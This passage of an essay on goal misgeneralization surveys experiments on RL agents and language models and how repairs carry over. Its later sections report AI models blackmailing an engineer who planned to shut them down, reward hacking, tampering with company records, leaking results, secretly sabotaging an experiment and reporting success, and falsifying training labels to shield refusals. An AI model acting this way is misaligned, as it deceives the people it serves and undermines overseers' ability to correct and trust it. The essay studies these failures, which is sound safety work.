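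In most of the games, the agent either gets the reward or doesn't, so each failure does the same damage, and these experiments mainly measure how often failures happen.

### Moving the coin by degrees

After Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun agent ran past the coin when it was moved, they trained a series of agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in about 2% of the 100,000 training levels greatly reduced how often an agent missed the coin and ran to the end. Higher shares reduced it further.

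Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* without ever moving the coin, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It still got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that only ran and jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the trained agent's successes were probably accidents. (Armstrong and colleagues scored the agents differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.) A coin only a little to the left of the wall is probably still on the agent's route, so the smallest shifts may cause hardly any failures.

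Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead of the share of levels. They trained each agent with coins anywhere between a chosen point and the right-hand end of the level, then tested it on ranges of different widths, with 1,000 episodes per test. The agent trained only on coins at the very end scored poorly when coins could also be in the middle, but an agent trained on coins in the rightmost 20% of the level could collect them anywhere. Because they varied the test range too, this experiment comes closest to measuring failure against the size of a shift. However, each wider range still includes the coins near the wall, so an average score mixes small shifts with large ones.

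The 20% figure doesn't apply to other games. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. They placed the cheese randomly within a region in the upper right corner and varied the region's size from 1 to 16. Agents trained on larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large.

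The 2% figure doesn't either. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that Langosco and colleagues tried no share between zero and 2%. Their own finer sweep, from 0.001% to 10%, produced the thresholds of about 10% and 1% mentioned earlier, and a third maze game also had a threshold of about 10%. Longer training helped slightly in the game with the 1% threshold.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested individual agents on 122 versions of one maze, with the same walls and starting point but the cheese in different places. Many agents found the cheese in some places and missed it in others. Agents handled more positions when more of their training levels had separated the goals. So an agent can learn the intended goal only in part. This is encouraging for early warning, because moving the cheese around would expose such an agent. But an agent that handles most positions will pass most tests, so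 its remaining failures will be easier to miss.

### Failures that build up during a task

In another game from Langosco and colleagues, the agent collects keys in a maze and uses one to open each chest. It gets a reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so the agent needed only half the keys, but it still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

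Langosco and colleagues tested only these two ratios, but we can guess from the game's rules what would happen in between. Until there are more keys than chests, every key can open a chest, so collecting them all does little harm. After that, each extra key adds a pointless trip. A slow change in the ratio would probably produce no failures for a while and then a growing number of minor ones.

Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure just by letting an agent run for longer. Their monster gridworld is a 14-by-14 board that starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point for running into a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having, and then tested it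 on episodes of 200 steps. Trained agents had often destroyed all the monsters after about 25 steps, which made further shields useless. The agent trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields anyway, and got fewer apples than an agent trained on 200 steps. An agent trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200.

The agent trained on short episodes did collect some apples, so its behaviour was somewhere between the intended goal and "always prefer shields". Each mistake wasted only a little time. This looks like the early failure that optimists hope for, but a reviewer might not recognize it, because picking up a shield was the right move until the last monster disappeared and looked the same afterwards.

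Small failures don't always come first, even when the situation changes gradually and training never stops. In a second gridworld from Shah and colleagues, the agent earns 1 point for each tree it chops down and keeps learning throughout. There is room for ten trees. If n trees are left, the chance that a new one appears is

r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

The chance that a new tree grows is about 29% with nine trees left and about 9% with one, but only one in a million with none. At first the agent moved at random and seldom chopped anything. As it got better at chopping, its reward rose and the number of trees fell, until most of the 256 copies of the game had no trees at all. The agent then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing when they were scarce. Eventually the board usually had six to nine trees. When Shah and colleagues lowered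 the one-in-a-million chance to zero, the forest never recovered.

The agent's own skill caused this shift. Its reward peaked shortly before the collapse and so gave no warning, but the falling number of trees did. One could object that the agent was still learning from experience and hadn't settled on a wrong goal. Shah and colleagues reply in effect that everything the agent has experienced so far counts as its training data. Up to the peak, that data had always favoured chopping faster.

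### Changes made all at once

A first failure can be severe, as it was for the agent that followed its partner to coloured spheres even when the partner was wrong. In training, the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the route. Shah and colleagues tested the agent with an expert partner, one that moved randomly, and one that always went to a wrong sphere next, but not with one that was wrong about one sphere in five. Such a partner might have exposed the habit of following through a much smaller failure.

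Shah and colleagues found this failure in an existing agent. For most of their other examples, they designed a game to produce the failure, and they acknowledge that these examples are poor evidence of how common goal misgeneralization is in practice.

They also found a case in which distance from training predicted failure poorly. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of simple sums with two unknowns, in which the computer asked for both values and then gave the answer. Gopher asked the right questions when a sum had one or three unknowns, but asked needless ones when it had none, such as "What's 6?" for 6 + 2. A tester who went from two unknowns to one would have seen no sign of this. Asking at least one question is right whenever something is unknown, so the learned rule conflicted with the intended one only when there were no unknowns.

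Some changes are abrupt only because the experimenters made them so. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. They could have changed the colour in small steps, which might have shown at what point the agent switched from one object to the other.

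A recent experiment with language models has the same limitation. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A. The reward was right every time, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by choosing A. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same problems with the correct answers shuffled. They then tested the models on 135 problems with the correct answers in random positions. Llama 3.1-8B got 82% of the test problems right after the shuffled training and 31% after the biased training, and the share of its answers that were A rose from 26% to 94%. The larger models in the Qwen2.5 family stayed accurate after the biased training. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because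 one of these Qwen models is slightly smaller than the Llama model.

The models had often kept the ability to solve the problems. An AI judge found that in about 66% of cases, one smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, picked a wrong option even though its reasoning supported the correct answer. A stricter check, which looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning, gave a figure of 19%. The reasoning in these cases showed that the model had solved the problem and then chosen A, so accuracy alone would make it look worse at maths than it was.

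Mishra and colleagues always put the correct answer at A in the biased training and always shuffled the positions in the test, so they didn't measure a partial shift. But if a model always chooses A, the number of failures grows in proportion to the shift. If 1% of the correct answers move elsewhere, the model gets 1% of the questions wrong, and if 10% move, it gets 10% wrong.

The harm from each failure need not grow smoothly. Mishra and colleagues also asked their models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The most susceptible model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B. This was a single artificial question, and most of the larger models almost never gave the harmful answer. But the model had shown the same habit of choosing option A in the maths test, and only the content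 of that option had changed. Someone who had seen the maths errors would have been warned about the habit, but not about how much harm it could do elsewhere.

### Longer tasks for language-model agents

The games are now mostly of historical interest, because current systems learn from far more varied data. For language-model agents, task length is a natural thing to vary by degrees, and several groups have done so since 2025. They mostly study goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from a goal given in its instructions. These studies show whether longer tasks lead to more wrong behaviour, though goal drift isn't quite goal misgeneralization, because the goal comes from a prompt rather than from training.

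Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agents' main goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies in the fund, but their instructions told them to pursue profit first and switch back once they had reached a target. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 steps and then watched the next ten. They measured drift in two ways:

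- Drift through action = φ(baseline) − φ(test), where φ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into low-emission stocks.
- Drift through inaction = ψ(test) − ψ(baseline), where ψ is the share of the final portfolio still in high-emission stocks.

Drift is measured against a baseline agent that pursues the main goal from the start. If the baseline agent puts 80% of its money into the right stocks and the tested agent puts in 60%, the drift is 0.2. If the tested agent puts in a larger share than the baseline agent, the drift counts as zero.

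All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted very little even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of text, and it never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell in between. Without outside pressure to chase profits, it bought almost only the right stocks but increasingly failed to sell the old ones, a problem that a reviewer who checked only its purchases would have missed.

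Arike and colleagues then tested why the length of the profit phase mattered. When they replaced the phase with meaningless text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents tend to copy their own earlier actions in the record, and that length matters because a longer phase contains more to copy. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

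Newer models did much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put several models from 2025 under 30 steps of steady pressure to give up their goal, and found almost no drift in any of them. They then had the same models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction and mostly made the drift worse. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

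The length of the inherited record also mattered. Menon and colleagues ran a version in which the goal changed partway through. GPT-4o mini worked through a first phase of 16 or 32 steps and ten more steps after the change, and then another model took over. After the 16-step phase, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably returned to zero drift within ten steps. After the 32-step phase, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models usually recognized the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku had. In the test with steady pressure, gradually lengthening these models' own runs to 30 steps would have revealed almost nothing about how they behave after taking over from another agent. When the goal changed partway through, however, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 drifted noticeably even in their own runs. The same test with patients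 in a simulated emergency room suggested that the effect depends heavily on the setting. All these models are now at least a year old.

Longer work can also make failures more erratic. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) compares attempts at the same question or programming task, so that harder tasks don't distort the result. It reports that errors become less consistent from one attempt to the next as the reasoning or the series of actions gets longer. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports a related pattern from 100 tasks, each run ten times with four models. Tasks that took more steps had more varied sequences of actions, with a correlation of 0.51 overall, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.74 for Llama. Erratic failures look more like lost competence than steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They are also harder to learn from, because a developer who replays the task may not see the same failure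 again.

However, the number of steps is a crude measure of a shift. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may be the result of errors and not their cause. In its main example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two had outside effects, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person. Counting only outside effects would better indicate how much damage a longer task makes possible.

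Some direct evidence on stakes comes from simulations in *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), where the rate of misaligned behaviour was 70.3% when the stakes were high and 88.2% when they were low. This favours the view that small failures come first, since agents that break rules more readily when little is at stake give people more chances to find out. But serious failures were still common. The rate also varied with feedback, from 64.1% when the simulated environment firmly rejected violations to 98.7% when it gave only minor warnings. After the sixth round of interaction, the agents moved from active violations to avoidance and stalling.

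Even if failures become more common in longer tasks, reviewers may find a smaller share of them. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well language models can judge the individual steps in records of other agents' work. On the longest quarter of the records, the models' accuracy at finding the first error, which matters most for early warning, was 10.79 to 21.67 percentage points lower. Their accuracy on individual steps fell less, by 3.8 to 13.49 points.

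### The missing experiment

The coin experiments vary the training data and then test agents that no longer learn. The goal drift tests don't retrain the models either. The agent in the tree game keeps learning, but Shah and colleagues didn't control the speed of the shift. None of these experiments retrains a deployed agent while its situation changes slowly, and then compares the result with a sudden change of the same size.

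To do this in CoinRun, researchers could start with an agent trained on coins at the right-hand end and move the coins a little further left in each round. After a fixed delay, they would retrain the agent on the levels it had just played. They would repeat the experiment at several speeds, including a single jump, and with several delays. In some later levels, as in Plaut's deadly version of the game, an agent that reached the wall without the coin could die. They would mainly measure how many harmless failures came before the first deadly one, and what share of those failures a reviewer found in a random sample. Another group of agents could train on the same levels in random order, to show whether the gradual sequence had helped.

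The maze results suggest that slow change might not reduce the total number of failures. Suppose an agent plays 1,000 mazes between rounds of retraining and fails whenever the cheese is away from the corner. Suppose also that retraining on the latest mazes corrects the agent only once 10% of them have the cheese away from the corner. If the share of such mazes jumps straight to 10%, the agent fails 100 times before the correction. If the share rises by 2 percentage points per round, the agent fails 20 + 40 + 60 + 80 + 100 = 300 times. If the share rises by 0.1 points per round, the agent fails 5,050 times over 100 rounds.

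Slow change gives people more time to notice a failure and add training examples of the same kind, so they don't have to wait for the share to reach 10%. The 10% threshold comes from agents that trained on a fixed mixture from the beginning. An agent that has already learned the wrong goal might need more or fewer examples.

A version for language models could start with Mishra and colleagues' training and then move a growing share of the correct answers away from option A. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026) already describes tests that vary one disturbance at a time, such as noise or spreading hazards, for five language-model agents. But these tests record only the agents' win rate, averaged over five episodes per setting, and a win rate can't show whether an agent lost because it pursued the wrong goal or because it became less capable. Researchers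 would also have to record what the agents were pursuing when they lost.

If the slow runs produced many harmless failures before the first deadly one and the sudden jump produced few or none, that would be good evidence for introducing changes gradually. It would be much weaker evidence about a system that behaves well while it waits for power, since a CoinRun agent has nothing to gain by waiting.

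## Do repairs carry over to the next setting?

Harmless failures help prevent a later deadly one only if repairing them also changes what the system does in the deadly situation, which it has not yet met. Suppose a company corrects its refund system after a mistake on a $640 refund. The system will handle $10,000 refunds properly if it learns the intended goal from the correction, but if it learns only to be careful with refunds of about $640, it will make a new mistake when its limit is next raised. The theoretical case for online training doesn't settle which of these the system will learn, because it concerns how a system adapts to situations after meeting them.

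### A model that learned one year at a time

Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model whose repairs never carry over. They gave Gemma 3 1B Instruct easy multiple-choice questions, each with a year from 2024 to 2027 written above it. The year had no bearing on the answer. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,753 examples that mixed three behaviours:

- Cutoff-2024 answers questions labelled 2024 and refuses all later ones.
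- Cutoff-2025 answers questions labelled 2024 or 2025 and refuses later ones.
- Cutoff-2026 answers everything up to 2026 and refuses 2027.

These three behaviours made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples. Every response named the behaviour it came from, so the researchers could see which one the model was following. After fine-tuning, the model followed Cutoff-2024 in 78% of cases.

The researchers then simulated online training with two rounds of reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers. After a round on questions labelled 2025, the model followed Cutoff-2025 81% of the time. After a round on questions labelled 2026, it followed Cutoff-2026 96% of the time. Each round improved its accuracy on that round's year, but its accuracy on 2027 stayed at zero.

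The reward was correct in both rounds, and the model could answer the same kind of question under an earlier label, so this was not a capability failure. A developer who looked only at the latest year would have seen each repair succeed. If the failure in 2027 had been a catastrophe instead of a refusal, those repairs would not have prevented it.

Barzdukas and colleagues considered a more worrying case, in which a model behaves well on tasks from before its latest training cutoff and pursues other goals on later ones. Each update might change the model's estimate of the cutoff but leave this rule intact.

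### How training selects a behaviour

Their explanation treats the model as a mixture of fixed policies. For a prompt x, the probability of a response y is

π_w(y | x) = Σ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x), summed over the policies i,

where wᵢ is the weight of policy πᵢ. Let rᵢ be the average reward that policy i earns on the training questions, and let R̄ = Σ wᵢrᵢ be the average for the whole mixture. Suppose that training can change only the weights. It does this through a score ηᵢ for each policy, with wᵢ proportional to e^ηᵢ, and each score changes at the rate

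wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄).

A policy's score rises if it gets more reward than the average and falls if it gets less, but the policies themselves don't change. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every policy with less than the highest reward eventually loses all its weight.

Cutoff-2025 and Cutoff-2026 both answer questions labelled 2025, so they earn the same reward on them. Suppose they always answer correctly, for a reward of 1, and that a refusal earns 0. With starting weights of 80%, 15% and 5%, the average reward is 0.2. The score of Cutoff-2025 then rises at a rate of 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and that of Cutoff-2026 at only 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. Barzdukas and colleagues prove in general that, among equally good policies, the one that starts with more weight keeps increasing its lead. In the experiment, Cutoff-2025 was three times as common as Cutoff-2026 in the training examples and at least four times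 as common after the first round.

So the model had a broader behaviour available that would also have handled 2026, but training favoured the narrower one because it was more common at the start. If we added a fourth policy that answers questions from every year and gave it a starting weight of 1%, the first repair would still mostly strengthen Cutoff-2025. If its starting weight were 30%, the same data and reward would favour this general policy, and the improvement would carry over to every later year.

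For 2027, the result follows from the design. All three policies refuse those questions, so no choice of weights could have produced an answer. In the idealized model, even training on 2027 would change nothing, since every policy would earn zero, though a real network might produce a correct answer by chance and learn from it. Barzdukas and colleagues rightly call their constructions existence proofs. They show that correct rewards and regular retraining can leave the next failure unfixed, but not how often this happens in models that weren't built to fail.

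The effect does not depend on the year labels. In the simplest version, the labels were A and B, and training on A raised accuracy on A from 40% to 63% while accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero. A model with 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern. The researchers also removed the labels and used two different sets of questions, one of them a reading-comprehension test. Training on reading comprehension doubled the score on that test, from about 17% to 34%, while the score on the other set fell from about 37% to zero.

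In another version, the model had learned to answer A questions when its written reasoning was in English and B questions when it was in Chinese. Rewarding correct answers to B questions made the model reason in Chinese almost always, although the reward did not depend on language, and its accuracy on A questions fell from 55% to 11%. Rewarding one habit can therefore also reinforce others that the model learned with it.

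A developer could have found the 2027 problem in minutes by writing "2027" above some old questions. This is a good reason to test every repair on situations beyond those that prompted it. But to work out the date, a capable model might look for evidence that testers can't fake. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest removing information about dates from prompts where possible.

### What earlier training leaves behind

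How well a repair carries over depends on what the system had already learned, which is unknown in advance for most systems. Brown and Young studied this dependence in their maze agents without building in any particular failure. They trained 96 of the 108 agents described earlier on two goals in sequence. Training on the second goal resembles a repair because it changes what earns reward for an agent that already pursues something else.

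The new training usually added to the old preferences instead of replacing them. An agent that learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Across all the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal were valued much more than they would have been without the first stage.

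When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Pursuing red objects already earned most of the reward, so there was little pressure to learn about crosses. The same could happen to a repair if the old proxy also does fairly well on the new examples. If a CoinRun developer moved the coins but always kept them to the right, training would strengthen "move right" and teach the agent little about coins.

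Persistence can also help developers, because they don't have to repeat good early training if it survives later training on other tasks. The maze results don't show how far this extends to language models. In an account of its work with automated alignment researchers, Anthropic says it did not test whether the improvements survived extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Predicting choices from training history

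Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its list of training goals. Their method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, one for each colour and shape. An object with features φ has the value

V = φ · Sw,

where S is a table that records how strongly each feature affects learning and how much learning about one feature spills over to another. The higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to go to it.

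To predict the effect of a training stage, the method simulates training on these ten numbers. If the maze contains only the goal and training runs to completion, each stage changes w to

w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ,

where φ now describes the goal and τ reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. The part in round brackets is the gap between the goal's present value and the value that training aims for. The formula closes that gap by the shortest route and leaves everything else as it was.

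A simplified example shows why old values persist. Suppose all features affect learning equally without any spillover, all values start at zero, and training brings the total value of the rewarded object's features to 2. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 1 each. A red cross is then already worth 1, so training on it in the second stage adds only 1 more, split evenly between red and cross. The agent ends with red at 1.5, diamond at 1 and cross at 0.5. If offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, it will favour the diamond, even though its latest training rewarded only a cross. An agent trained only on the red cross would have favoured the cross.

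In the real mazes, some features had much stronger effects than others, and crosses had the strongest. Brown and Young estimated one set of 57 numbers, comprising S, τ and a starting value, from the behaviour of 298 agents, including some trained with an extra, worthless object in the maze.

The accuracy of about 90% mentioned earlier came from scores that Brown and Young fitted to each agent's own choices rather than predicted from its training history. Predictions from training history got the direction right in 87.71% of the clear-cut comparisons when these included the option of reaching neither object, and in 79.03% when they involved only the two objects. Both figures come from a model fitted to all the data, so they probably overstate its accuracy slightly.

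In a harder test, Brown and Young fitted the model only to agents with one training stage and then used it to predict the behaviour of agents with two. They scored the predictions by their divergence from the observed frequencies, where zero is perfect. The method scored 0.185, much better than the 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely, and a version that used only the last goal scored 0.264. A version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.202, so the order mattered less than the list of goals.

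Before a jump, a method like this could help developers compare possible repairs without carrying them all out. They could simulate each one, reject those predicted to leave the old goal strong, and concentrate their tests on situations where the predicted choice was wrong. The method would be most useful for situations they can't test safely.

The approach would also be hardest to trust in that setting. Brown and Young knew which features mattered because they had designed the objects, and they estimated each feature's effect from choices that involved it. If a system had its first real chance to seize power, its developers would have no such choices to learn from, and they might not know which features of the situation it responds to. The maze experiments also used only one type of network, with one training run for each sequence of goals. The results make it reasonable to try the approach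 on small language models, where researchers could check predictions before anything depends on them.

### From chat to agentic work

For language models, the most important case is the move from answering questions to acting with tools. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an Anthropic experiment from November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. The models had learned reward hacking (getting a high reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and had become misaligned more broadly. Anthropic's researchers then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. According to the summary, misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some agentic tests.

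The original fault was a reward that reinforced cheating, so this was not goal misgeneralization as defined here. It is still good evidence about repairs. The developers found a fault and trained against it, and the model then passed tests that resembled the training. But much of the fault remained in the setting where a model can do more damage.

Dubiński and colleagues found weaker traces of the same problem. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which made it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects, and then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless chat. Its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on the usual test questions, but was 0.41% when they asked it to format its answers as Python code. Models trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat gave misaligned answers 25% of the time with the same formatting, so the later training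 had probably removed most of the problem with that formatting too.

Mixing in good examples from the start worked less well. Trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat, GPT-4o looked fine on ordinary questions but gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked for code formatting. In another experiment, the researchers trained it on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A tester who knew about the recipes would think to ask about fish, but anyone else probably never would.

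Anthropic saw the gap between chat and agentic work in its own models. In 2025, its researchers put Claude models in a fictional company, where the models learned that an engineer was about to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models blackmailed the engineer. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to situations missing from the safety training. Nearly all of that training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of chats without tools, which had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat. They suggest that in an agentic setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text about how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. In one related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, so part of its good behaviour seems to have been tied to the name.

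This is closer to goal misgeneralization than the reward-hacking case is, because the main fault was in what the training covered and not in what it rewarded. But Kutasov and colleagues infer this cause from which repairs worked, and they don't claim to have ruled out every other contributing cause.

The obvious first repair was to train on thousands of scenarios much like the test, each with a response in which the model behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Responses that also explained the ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of them to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the test made the known failure harder to see without reducing misalignment in a broader automated audit.

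A different repair carried over much better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote chats in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice. The model has no tools in these chats and is not in danger itself. Yet this training matched the best result above with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did best in the broader audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

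So training on chat can correct agentic behaviour, and the 70% figure is not a general limit. Corrections seem to carry over when the examples give the model a reason that also applies in other settings. Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding tools to ordinary safety chats helped a little, even though the model had no use for them. In experiments with a smaller model, the gains from training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through further reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning also aimed at harmlessness.

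### After the blackmail test

Anthropic reports in a shorter version of the post, also called *Teaching Claude why*, that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Claude Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Haiku 4.5 had trained on near-copies of the test, so its score is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that Sonnet 4.5, the only other released model with that training, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike the test.

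In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used simulations to look for other failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, a research agent objects to an experiment that its team has decided to run. In another, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to tidy up records that show a hidden payment to himself. In a third, an agent receives evidence that its company is about to publish a misleading safety result.

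In the remaining case study, a model has to label records of another model's work. The other model has refused, on ethical grounds, an instruction such as helping with mass surveillance, so the correct label is "non-compliant". According to the prompt, developers will use records with this label to train future models not to refuse in this way. The table gives the results for five Claude models, with 20 runs per model in the first three columns and 90 in the last.

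| Model | Openly interfered with the experiment | Tampered with company records | Leaked confidential results | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 62.2% |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 83.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 74.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 82.2% |

A model can stop blackmailing people in one fictional company and still overstep its authority in others. But the table also shows that none of these models secretly interfered with the experiment, whereas Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs, in one case replacing the data with zeros and then reporting success. Most of the Claude models also tampered with records much less often than DeepSeek V4, which did it in every run, or GPT-5.4, which did it in 17 runs.

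These comparisons can't show how much the blackmail repair achieved. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and adjusted them against particular models, so the rates aren't a fair ranking of the models. They also didn't report results for Claude Opus 4, which had the highest blackmail rate. Running it through the same four scenarios would be a simple way to test whether the later models had improved on failures that nobody had trained against.

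The labelling results may reflect safety training that carried over too far. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that the label "compliant" would count against the behaviour, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in only 3.3% of cases, compared with 74.4% before the reversal. In its written reasoning, it often described the label as a way to protect refusals it considered right. Anthropic presumably wants its models to value such refusals, but not to falsify records to defend them. Giving the models an explicit option to decline helped a lot, though Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time.

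There is also some doubt about the original repair. Lynch and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognizing a test, and its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%. This suggests that some of the improvement might not carry over to situations the model takes to be real, although side effects of the suppression could also explain the increase.

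False labels are a particular problem for online training, where an AI judge may decide which behaviour earns reward. Suppose an agent secretly blocks an experiment it objects to, and the judge shares the objection and labels the work compliant. The failure meets the conditions for early warning because it occurred at low stakes and left a record, but the next round of training will reinforce it.

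## Do AI deployments drift or jump?

If people change how they use an AI system in small steps, a repair doesn't have to carry over far. With agents, much of the change is in autonomy, the freedom to take many actions with tools without a person approving each one. A more autonomous agent makes more decisions before anyone checks them, and it may also face situations it never faced under supervision.

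Some of the most detailed public data on this come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which uses two sources. The first is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the researchers could follow whole sessions. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running a program or sending a message) from Anthropic's public API, through which customers' own software uses Claude models. The API sample covers thousands of customers, but the researchers had to judge each action alone because they couldn't reliably link a customer's requests into sessions.

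### Longer turns and fewer approvals

The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

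The longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. If better models had been the only cause, Anthropic would have expected a jump at each release. It thinks regular users also came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious work, while the product improved. After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that people had returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work, and that the mix of sessions had changed because the user base doubled between January and mid-February.

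A shift in the mix of turns can change this figure even if nobody behaves differently. If the number of turns doubles and all the new ones are short, the share of turns longer than, say, 40 minutes halves, and the new 99.9th percentile equals the old 99.8th.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary.

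That may be a sensible way to supervise a coding agent, but approval comes before an action, whereas an interruption often comes after the agent has acted. A user who is watching can undo a bad file edit but can't take back an email to a customer. The interruption rate also doesn't show how often users caught an agent pursuing the wrong goal. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

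Claude Code also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This gives some support to Plaut's proposal that agents should ask for help. But only 11% of the agent's stops were requests for approval before an action, and Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

### How much is at stake

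For the API sample, the researchers had Claude rate the risk and autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10. Most calls were low-risk. About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. That share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for complex work. Nearly half of all calls were for software engineering, and no other field made up more than a few per cent.

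Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000 in the sample, appeared to be irreversible, but long tasks contain many calls. If an agent made 100 tool calls in a task, and each had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of such tasks would include at least one irreversible action. The true share is probably lower, because these actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work, such as sending messages to customers.

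All these figures come from one provider, and the model rated its own use. For privacy reasons the researchers couldn't read the underlying data, although they checked the ratings against internal data where possible. Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is probably too high. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Some of the actions may also have been simulated. Anthropic can't tell whether an agent's financial trades really took place, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

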